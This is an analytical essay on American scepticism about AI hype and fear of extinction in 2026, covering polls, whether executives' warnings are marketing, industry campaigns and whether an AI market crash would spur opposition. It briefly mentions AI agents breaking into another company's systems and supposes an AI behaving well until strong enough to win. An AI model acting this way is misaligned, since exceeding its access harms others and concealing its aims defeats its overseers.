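| Fight for the Future | Not its main complaint | Possibly | Yes, strictly |
| Trump | No | No | Voluntary measures only |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No | Yes | Yes, with a ban on superintelligence |

Hype sceptics and people who fear extinction can support the same audits or liability rules. They are less likely to agree about banning superintelligence. Someone who thinks nobody can build it might see a ban as harmless, or might oppose it for giving legal force to "criti-hype", criticism that accepts exaggerated claims about what a technology can do.

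Many ordinary people may doubt the hype about AI and also fear its future. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. Its example was a manager who uses AI to search and write emails and doesn't understand the fuss, while people at Anthropic spend all day with models the public hasn't seen. The manager is a composite, not a survey result, but the example shows how someone could consistently hold both attitudes.

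### How the advertising claim is supposed to work

The claim that warnings are advertising has four steps:

1. Saying that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is extremely powerful.
2. Investors, customers or officials who hear this put a higher value on the company's products.
3. Company heads know this and give the warnings for that reason.
4. The warnings are therefore no evidence of danger.

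The last step doesn't follow from the others. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. If the first three steps were true, it would be sensible to give less weight to what executives say and rely on people with nothing to sell. The claim also cannot explain Bostrom's warnings before these companies existed, or Hinton's after he left Google.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the second step as part of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They accept that investment grew alongside the warnings. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused this growth, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both attracted the money and alarmed people.

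They add that frightening the public would be a risky strategy because it invites regulation. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. That would be odd if OpenAI thought talk of danger was good for business.

These objections are reasonable, but the paper is a philosophical analysis and does not measure how investors respond to warnings. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. The argument also concerns talk of extinction in general. An executive speaking to investors might benefit from a warning even if the wider debate does not increase investment.

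Another version of the claim is about regulation, and it can be true even if warnings attract no investors. The partisan newsletter *Dossier* argued in *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* that Amodei and his allies wanted an AI cartel, because smaller competitors could not afford to comply with strict rules. LeCun made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. This is a good reason to examine the details of any rules the companies propose, but a weaker reason to oppose rules in general, since lawmakers can exempt small companies or, as Greer wanted, write the rules without the executives' help.

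### What companies gain and lose by warning

There is some evidence that warnings help companies raise money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) noted that Amodei justifies Anthropic by arguing that careful developers should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do, an argument that only makes sense if AI is dangerous. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called such commentary "part fundraising", along with self-justification, a bid for attention and a little ego. The consultant Paul Keary replied that some executives say their concern is genuine.

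Dowling's remark is an informed guess, and the $30 billion doesn't show that he is right. Investors may have wanted a share of Anthropic because its products were selling. Other companies, such as Meta, have spent enormous sums on AI while warning much less about it.

The harm that fear of AI does to AI companies is easier to see. After Coxon's resignation, Axios reported that the companies were "in full panic" and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of a blind race to build a "death machine". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses the race with China, said guardrails were needed. Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса* reported that Altman had ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026 because of safety questions. Delaying a listing is expensive,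 which suggests that the company's safety concerns are not just advertising, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay.

Public opinion of AI was already getting worse. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (May 2026) cited YouGov polling in which negative views rose from 34 per cent to just over half in three years. It also reported that the backlash was beginning to slow the industry. Warnings of extinction were only one possible cause, alongside concerns about jobs, deepfakes and electricity bills.

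Advertising spending is a fairly direct test of whether fear of AI sells AI. If it did, the companies and their backers could be expected to pay to spread it. But the best-documented campaign to warn people, an $8 million series of advertisements in favour of regulation, was paid for by a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute (Combs, 2026, *Protect what's human*). Even these advertisements were about childhood, creativity and work rather than extinction. Technology executives spent money on a more cheerful message, trying to improve the public's opinion of data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*).

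The test is not conclusive, because an interview is free and a company might frighten investors while reassuring voters. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that warnings are mainly advertising, and it is compatible with Dowling's more modest view that self-interest is one motive among several. Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether the share prices of AI companies rise or fall when their executives warn of disaster.

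### What Americans think of the executives

The Express Tribune reported that in Politico's September 2026 poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The remaining quarter or so apparently chose neither. These answers don't cover people who think the leaders are sincere but also welcome the publicity, or who suspect them of wanting rules that hurt competitors.

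People can believe that the executives are sincere without trusting them. In Quinnipiac's poll later that month, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are about right, at least about a quarter of Americans must distrust these leaders and still think they mean what they say about extinction.

Someone who calls the warnings marketing may still think AI is dangerous. SBS's *미국인 63%는 AI가 인류 멸망시킬 가능성 우려* reports that in the Politico poll, 15 per cent saw very little risk that AI would destroy humanity, 7 per cent saw none and 15 per cent did not know. The published figures do not show how far the 22 per cent who saw little or no risk overlap with the 26 per cent who called the warnings marketing. Anywhere from none to all of the 26 per cent could also have seen at least a moderate risk. Politico could show the overlap by publishing a cross-tabulation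 of the two questions.

### Baum on scepticism as a political tool

Companies can also use doubt to serve their own interests. In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued that scepticism about superintelligence could become a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for other purposes.

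Baum's model was the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted the idea that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled, to make regulation seem premature. They aimed this message at officials and the public, since they did not need to convince scientists. Fossil fuel companies later did much the same over climate change. Baum thought the AI industry could do so too, because large companies would have profits to protect, there were already honest sceptics to quote, and nobody could quickly settle the question with data. He also thought AI academics might play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, which had collapsed before when grand predictions failed.

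GCRI's *October Newsletter* summarised the finding as "small hints" of politicised scepticism in 2018, with potential for much more if regulation became a serious prospect. Regulation had become a serious prospect by 2026.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, makes the comparison with tobacco and oil more bluntly, and calls some doubters "deniers". But the comparison is seriously flawed, because the evidence that smoking kills came from studies of people who had smoked, whereas there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Leading scientists such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether it could. The consensus that Yampolskiy cites is largely that of AI safety researchers, who mostly chose the field because they were worried. He is right that AI developers have a conflict of interest, but safety researchers' jobs also depend on people taking the risk seriously.

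The industry's campaigns of 2025 and 2026 only partly fit Baum's prediction. Money did arrive once regulation looked likely, including through the campaign committee Leading the Future and its sister nonprofit, Build American AI. But most of the known messages changed the subject rather than disputing the science. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reported that Build American AI first paid influencers to praise American AI in posts about family life, and later encouraged them to describe China's progress as a threat. Marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reported that one suggested script had the speaker worry that China would get her children's data and take American jobs. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the group.

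One alleged operation was closer to the tobacco strategy. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, by a critic of the industry, describes an investigation in which the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the watchdog Tyler Johnston connected Build American AI to two Twitter accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" pretended to fear AI and posted violent messages, including a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, somebody was trying to make people who fear extinction look foolish and dangerous instead of answering their arguments.

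The industry had a good reason not to deny the risk openly, because several company heads had publicly affirmed it. Companies might still deny it later, as ExxonMobil's publicity cast doubt on climate science that its own scientists had confirmed. So far, the most prominent denial of extinction risk has come from President Trump, and the industry presumably did not pay him to make it. Secret campaigns are hard to count, so the known ones may not be typical.

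### What AI's progress in 2026 changed

The capability gains of 2026 refuted some of sceptics' specific claims about AI. For example, Tech Policy Press' undated article *What happens when superintelligence doesn't appear in a few months* described language models as "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math". In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected and slightly smaller set of these problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

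Some doubts about AI's capability remain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best AI score was below 1 per cent in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the testers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. It is debatable which score better reflects the model's own ability. Marcus still disputed in September that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He may be right, but denying that Astra is AGI is a much weaker claim than saying that AI barely works.

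Better models don't guarantee profits. If five companies can sell a system that proves theorems, competition may push prices too low to recover the cost of building it, and customers will get most of the benefit.

The gains matter more to the debate about extinction, but they do not settle it. Someone who dismissed the risk only because AI was weak now has much less reason to do so. Thorstad's objection about power-seeking never depended on AI being weak, so better models do not resolve it. Evidence on how capable systems behave when people try to restrict or stop them would be more relevant than higher scores on mathematics tests.

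The claim that AI companies' warnings are advertising also needs revising. Critics could once say that companies invented a danger to make weak products look impressive, but by late 2026 the products were impressive, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. An honest warning about such a product may also advertise it, so the fact that a warning makes AI sound powerful is no longer much evidence that it is false.

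## Whether a fall in AI investment would turn scepticism into organised opposition

If AI companies can't earn back what investors have spent on them, investors will eventually stop funding them. Some opponents of the companies are preparing for that moment because they expect it to lead people who doubt AI to organise against it. Others think a crash would make AI look too weak to worry about. American share prices fell sharply in November 2026, but the fall was much smaller than the crash either side had in mind, so it only partly tests their views.

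### Four things that can fall

A fall in AI investment may mean a fall in any of four things. Share prices reflect what investors will pay now for a company's future profits. Venture funding is money for young companies not yet listed on a stock exchange. Capital spending is money spent on lasting equipment such as chips and data centres. Revenue is what customers pay.

Suppose a company rents out computers to AI developers. Interest rates rise, investors put a lower value on its distant profits, and its share price halves. Its revenue holds up because its customers still pay, and its capital spending continues for a while because it has already ordered next year's chips. A start-up with no profits and no shares to sell may find that nobody will fund it.

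Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value after the internet boom of the 1990s, while its revenue rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002. Its share price in 2001 was a poor guide to the future of online shopping. For existential risk from AI, capital spending probably matters most, because developers need chips and data centres to train more powerful models. A fall in share prices slows developers only if it also makes it harder for them to raise money.

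### The case for preparing for a crash

Remmelt Ellen, an activist who publishes under his first name, set out the argument in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year and could lose users to cheaper rivals. He expected the following steps:

1. Investors stop covering the losses, and AI companies run short of money.
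2. Their executives, distracted and poorer, struggle to resist coordinated efforts to restrict them.
3. Journalists turn against companies they used to admire.
4. The public becomes angry about the wasted money and the harm the companies have done.
5. Groups that have prepared use this anger to win lasting restrictions.

Ellen would rather campaign while the companies are weak than wait for an AI accident that kills many people and shocks others into acting. An accident bad enough to convince everyone would mean that AI was already very dangerous, and the industry might still get money to develop supposedly safer versions.

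He thinks the AI safety community is badly prepared for the last step. Many of its members, expecting AI to become powerful soon, took jobs advising institutions, and few have experience of civil disobedience or of uniting rival civic groups. He therefore wants donors to fund a separate movement. McCarthy and Zald's work also suggests that anger achieves little without organisation.

Ellen's forecasts have had mixed success. One post in his series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025) was about mobilising for a crash in 2025, which didn't come. He also wrote that the bubble would most likely burst by 2027, which could still happen. But the companies' finances have changed. According to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Its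 net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly because of non-cash accounting charges. Anthropic was therefore much closer to covering its costs than Ellen's description suggests.

The argument also requires four more steps to follow a crash. If each step had a 60 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 13 per cent. The 60 per cent is invented, and a severe crash would make every step more likely, but a reader who finds each step plausible can still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

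### Why a crash might protect the companies

A crash could persuade people that AI is harmless. Ellen concedes this, writing that scepticism would peak and that people would ridicule anyone who warned about powerful AI. He answers that many useful restrictions, such as limits on computing power and liability for faulty products, don't require the public to believe in powerful AI. That is a good answer if the aim is to restrain the companies. But if he is right, more people would act against the AI industry while fewer feared extinction, and support for a ban on superintelligence might shrink.

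How far people would dismiss the danger probably depends on what AI had already done. A fall in Nvidia's share price wouldn't make attacks by AI agents, like those of the summer of 2026, less likely. But people who had never heard of those attacks, like most participants in Engagious' focus groups, might well judge AI by the financial news.

A crash could also push AI out of the news. If it caused a recession, news coverage would shift to layoffs and mortgage arrears, and agenda-setting research suggests that voters would then rank those problems higher. Some existing opponents might also stop campaigning. If the company planning a data centre near Dana's home ran out of money, she would no longer have to go to meetings about the project or worry that it would raise her electricity bill.

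Governments may protect the industry. In a reply to Ellen, Karthik Tadepalli argued that the United States would support its AI companies because of competition from China, and that this would prevent a crash. Ellen disagreed, but said he might change his mind if, for example, the government awarded many more military contracts or provided aid on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, which subsidises the American chip industry.

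Some of that support may be hard to recognise. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use a distinction that law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Overt bailouts give a failing company cash or loan guarantees, while covert ones help it through looser rules, lower taxes or protection from competitors. They count the Senate's permitting bill as covert help because it would speed up data-centre construction. They also note that on 12 November 2026, while investors were selling AI shares, the White House asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer oppose the industry, and by their definition almost any policy friendly to it could count as a bailout. Trump had also favoured light rules before share prices fell, so the timing is weak evidence that he was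 responding to the market.

A government that owned part of an AI company would have a more direct reason to protect it. OpenAI's chief executive offered the United States a 5 per cent stake, and Townhall reported that the administration had considered it. Savers whose pensions hold AI shares have a similar interest, as do builders who work on data centres.

### Donors who own AI shares

Some of the AI safety community's largest donors would lose money in a crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, invested early in Anthropic. The far larger gift that Anthropic's co-founders have promised would shrink too.

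At the listing price of $83, the promised gift was worth $112 billion. According to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026), the shares closed their first day, 19 November, at $97.17, which raised the gift's value to about $131 billion. They fell 8 per cent the next day. Boursorama's *Les fluctuations brutales du marché de l'IA en novembre* reports that within a week they had dropped below $83 before recovering. At half the listing price, the gift would still be worth $56 billion.

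Even a severe crash might therefore leave the field with more money than it has had so far, provided that the co-founders give a reasonable share of their wealth to AI safety and don't wait for the share price to recover. The donors' incentives are a more serious problem for Ellen's plan, because people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares have an obvious reason not to fund a movement that hopes to exploit the company's weakness. Lower donations would also do more harm to research institutes and lobbyists working on extinction risk, who need salaries, than to local groups that can fight a data centre with volunteers.

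### Using job losses to win a ban

Another proposal relies on AI succeeding commercially. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term *cultural plateau* for a future in which humanity survives because it enforces a ban on dangerous AI research. To get there, they suggest "accident leveraging", or allowing AI accidents to happen and using them to win support. They reason that preventing small accidents also prevents the warnings that might have persuaded the public to accept a ban.

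Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. The plan also needs an accident that is neither too small nor too large. If an AI system killed a few people, its makers could say they had fixed the fault, and after a near-extinction it might be too late to stop the technology. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, and then there would be no warning.

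Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead. Suppose AI takes over most accounting work within two years. Accountants in many countries lose their jobs at once, and retraining seems pointless because AI may soon do their next job too. Unions, and perhaps small firms that can't compete, demand a halt to AI that could replace more people. A strict enough halt would also prevent superintelligence, even if few of the halt's supporters cared about extinction.

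The change must be fast to produce organised opposition. If AI replaces accountants over twenty years, governments can calm them with small concessions, and they may blame themselves for not learning new skills. People in Seismic's focus groups already tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, it might make sense to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, so that workers become angry enough to organise. They call this strategy "at the very least, ethically dubious", but they consider it less bad than allowing accidents, because society usually accepts that machines replace workers. They also list serious dangers, including an authoritarian backlash, tension between countries, and skilled unemployed people who use AI to do harm.

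The plan has a practical weakness that they partly acknowledge. A campaigner who had helped to speed up job losses could hardly lead the people who lost their jobs. One group would have to speed up automation while another organised its victims, and the plan would collapse if the public found out. But speeding up automation is unnecessary, because unions can organise against job losses that happen anyway.

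Another objection is that AI may become dangerous before it replaces many workers. One reply is that investors will pay for more powerful models only if earlier ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. But a company can make a lot of money from products that help workers without replacing them, and investors often fund companies for years before seeing a profit.

Their proposal depends on AI working so well that employers no longer need people, whereas Ellen's depends on AI disappointing its investors. A crash could still put many people out of work by causing a recession, but they would have more reason to demand public spending than a ban on AI.

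### Four earlier slumps

History offers some guidance on which laws follow when investment in a technology falls.

| Case | What fell | Who organised | What law followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI winters, 1970s and late 1980s | Research funding, and later sales of specialised AI computers | Almost nobody outside universities and funding agencies | None restricting AI |
| Dot-com crash, 2000–2002 | Share prices and venture funding | Mostly investors and their lawyers | Sarbanes–Oxley Act (2002), on company accounts |
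| Financial crisis, 2008 | House prices, bank shares, lending and jobs | Consumer groups and unions, the Tea Party, later Occupy | Dodd–Frank Act (2010), on banks and consumer credit |
| US nuclear power, 1970s | Orders for new reactors | Local residents and environmental groups | California's 1976 halt on new plants, and later limits in other states |

During the AI winters, funders lost patience with the field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had not delivered what its supporters promised, and funding for it fell. Nobody used the slump to demand safety rules, because a technology that hardly worked did not look dangerous. This is the best historical evidence that a crash makes AI seem harmless. But few people in 1973 had ever used AI or lived near a data centre built for it, so a crash today would happen in very different conditions.

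The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 78 per cent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. According to a draft congressional resolution by Casar (2026), the country did not recover the jobs it had lost until January 2005. Many people were furious, especially after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Congress responded with strict rules on company accounts but did not restrict the internet, because people were angry about the frauds rather than websites. Anger over wasted AI investment could similarly lead to tighter rules on data-centre debt without restricting which models companies can train.

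The crisis of 2008 did much more damage, with American unemployment reaching about 10 per cent. President Obama signed the period's main law, the Dodd–Frank Act, in July 2010. Occupy Wall Street, the most famous protest movement of the period, set up its camp in New York 14 months later, so it can't have produced the law. The act created a consumer protection agency that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed in 2007, before the worst of the crisis, so Ellen's emphasis on preparing before a crash looks sensible. But the government had rescued the banks first, as Tadepalli expects it to do for AI companies.

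Nuclear power is the closest comparison with data centres. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly, building costs and interest rates rose, and utilities later cancelled nearly all the reactors they had ordered since that year. Opponents were already active, and in 1977 police arrested about 1,400 people who had occupied a reactor site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. New orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

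California's halt on new nuclear plants also shows that an economic argument can succeed where a safety argument can't. In June 1976 the state banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The industry sued, because only the federal government may regulate reactor safety. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 on the grounds that the state's reason was economic, since reactors with nowhere to put their waste could become very expensive. Opponents of AI might similarly win more by complaining about electricity bills than about extinction. Existing American reactors kept running, however, and a slump in data-centre construction would also leave today's models running.

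Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule. In the last three, though, the law dealt fairly narrowly with what had made people angry.

### The fall of November 2026

American technology shares peaked on 6 October and then slid for a month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent to 24,315 on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, leaving it 11.9 per cent below its record. Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent that day and its rival AMD 17.3 per cent.

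Press accounts mostly blamed the elections for the selloff. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that investors feared the results would end the AI boom early or slow it significantly. *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout* (Laidley, 2026) quoted a strategist who thought investors feared restrictions by new Democratic governors. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

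Reporters have to explain every large market move and tend to choose whatever else is in the news, so their explanations alone are weak evidence. The pattern of losses is somewhat better evidence. Chipmakers, suppliers of power equipment and "neoclouds" (smaller companies that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out computing power) lost the most. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2 and 4 per cent. According to CNA, shares in the large cloud companies had held up the day before because investors thought that slower construction might curb the companies' spending. Higher interest rates can't explain that day's losses, since the yield on 10-year government bonds fell.

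The elections explain much less of the whole decline. *Aufschläge in New York* (2026) puts the Nasdaq Composite at 25,372 on 3 November, already about 8 per cent below the record. Roughly two-thirds of the fall to 5 November had therefore happened before anyone knew the election results. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* traces worry about the neoclouds' financing to a rise in interest rates late in the summer. In October, disappointing financial results from Alphabet and Amazon and rising borrowing costs for CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, added to the worry.

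Much of the bad news that followed had little to do with AI policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and that its board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump. Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent on 20 November after reports that regulators were investigating its accounts. Inflation reached 3.8 per cent. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, had at one point fallen about 20 per cent from its record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

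By December investors were moving money out of technology shares without leaving the market altogether. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reported that health-care companies led the gains on 2 December and that the Dow Jones index, which is less dependent on technology, had its longest run of rises since May 2025. On 4 December, 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 2.3 per cent to about 24,200. That was close to its level on 5 November and still about 4 per cent higher than at the start of the year.

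The other kinds of investment held up better than share prices.

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share prices | Nasdaq Composite about 12% below its October record; Nvidia down 27% in November |
| New money for AI companies | Anthropic raised a record $93.5 billion when it listed; the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record high |
| Capital spending | Almost $1 trillion in 2026; one analyst expected over $1 trillion in 2027, then slower growth |
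| Revenue | OpenAI reportedly missed its targets |

The evidence on revenue is thin. Duprey (2026), in *Nasdaq Composite Today*, relied on a single report about OpenAI, and a company can miss an ambitious target while its revenue grows quickly. The forecast for capital spending comes from Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology companies. He had expected growth in spending to peak in 2028 or 2029, but moved his forecast to 2027. He also thought that at least 10 per cent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never be built there. Some might be built abroad, since Meta's president said that every large cloud company was considering this.

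### Did opposition follow the fall?

Organised opposition to data centres came before the fall. The August protests, for example, took place before share prices peaked. If the press accounts of 5 November are right, opposition caused some of the fall, whereas Ellen expected a fall to produce opposition. A boom may be a good time to organise, because it puts data centres near people's homes and raises their bills.

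The clearest sign of scepticism about AI's finances turning into politics was a resolution against rescuing AI companies. Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, a Democratic congresswoman from California, introduced it in the House on 29 October with 11 other Democrats. Under the resolution, Congress would refuse extra money or exceptional regulatory help to insolvent AI companies or their lenders, and would support workers, retirees and poor communities instead. According to *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026), failing companies would go to bankruptcy court and their executives would have to give back their gains. Waters's support matters because she is likely to chair the House committee that oversees banks.

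In the draft, Casar warned that AI companies and related firms owe trillions of dollars and that their borrowing for data centres is several times their projected revenue. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* quotes him as fearing a collapse as serious as the dot-com crash or the 2008 crisis. He can consistently support both this resolution and the ban on superintelligence, because a company might run out of money or build something uncontrollable, and he wants Congress to be ready for either.

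Opposition to bailing out AI companies spread quickly. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* against any rescue and planned a similar Senate resolution, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Bernie Sanders told the companies that they would not get a bailout. Democrats expect the message to appeal to voters who distrust AI and corporate power, according to the news outlet Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). Some conservatives also liked the idea, and a Townhall columnist urged Republicans to adopt it, arguing that companies should pay for their own mistakes.

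The House resolution is not binding, and promises of this kind are hard to keep. The House rejected a bank rescue on 29 September 2008, then passed a revised version four days later, after share prices plunged. The resolution also would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. It was drafted before the elections and the worst of the selling, so the November losses can't have prompted it, although they probably helped Schiff's version get attention.

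There is little sign of protest over the losses themselves. Both parties in Congress responded to the November scandal at Nvidia mainly by pushing for tighter limits on chip sales to China. The anger was mostly about a rival power, not about waste as Ellen had expected. Limits on chips could still affect existential risk by slowing Chinese developers, though they would not slow American ones.

Other efforts to control AI went ahead. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They also cite a report that Lori Trahan was strengthening her FRONTIER Act, partly by requiring companies to disclose when AI systems help build new models. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all development of the most advanced AI. The group modelled it on the 1980s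 campaign for a nuclear freeze. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. He did not base his case on the fall in share prices, and the elections seem a more likely reason than that fall for most of this activity.

A fall of 12 per cent is also a poor test of what a fall of 78 per cent would do. Companies could still raise money and were still building, so Ellen's first step had hardly begun. Campaigns continued in November and new ones started, which is some evidence against the idea that any drop in prices calms opponents. But a month is too short to judge, and many of the campaigners had made their plans before October.

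### What would tell the predictions apart

Ellen and his critics both expect fear of extinction to fall after a crash, so a poll showing this would not settle the argument. Better evidence would be what people do about the companies and what help the government gives those companies.

| What to observe | If a crash builds opposition | If a crash protects the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that oppose AI companies | More members and larger protests within a year | Members leave, or move to other causes |
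| Reasons people give, unprompted, for opposing them | More mention waste and bailouts | Fewer people have a strong view |
| Congress | Binding limits on AI companies | Emergency loans, large contracts or looser rules |
| The industry's campaign money | Falls before the 2028 elections | Holds steady |
| Grants from donors who own AI shares | Others replace whatever they cut | Safety organisations shrink |

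Who led the opposition and when it grew would also help distinguish Ellen's proposal from Sterri and Skjelbred's. If unions led it while AI companies' revenue was rising, job losses would be the more likely cause. If it grew after revenue had fallen and data centres stood empty, the crash would be a better explanation.

Comparing towns could help separate the effects of a crash from those of an election or a scandal in the same month, which timing alone can't do. Investors turned against the neoclouds much more than against Amazon or Google, so a neocloud is more likely to abandon a planned data centre for lack of money. Researchers could list towns where residents were fighting a data centre planned by either kind of company in October 2026, and count the people at meetings a year later. They would need to look separately at the towns where the builder had pulled out. If residents there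 had moved on to campaigning for state or federal rules, a crash might strengthen the wider movement. If they had stopped campaigning, a crash would be more likely to end many local campaigns without replacing them.
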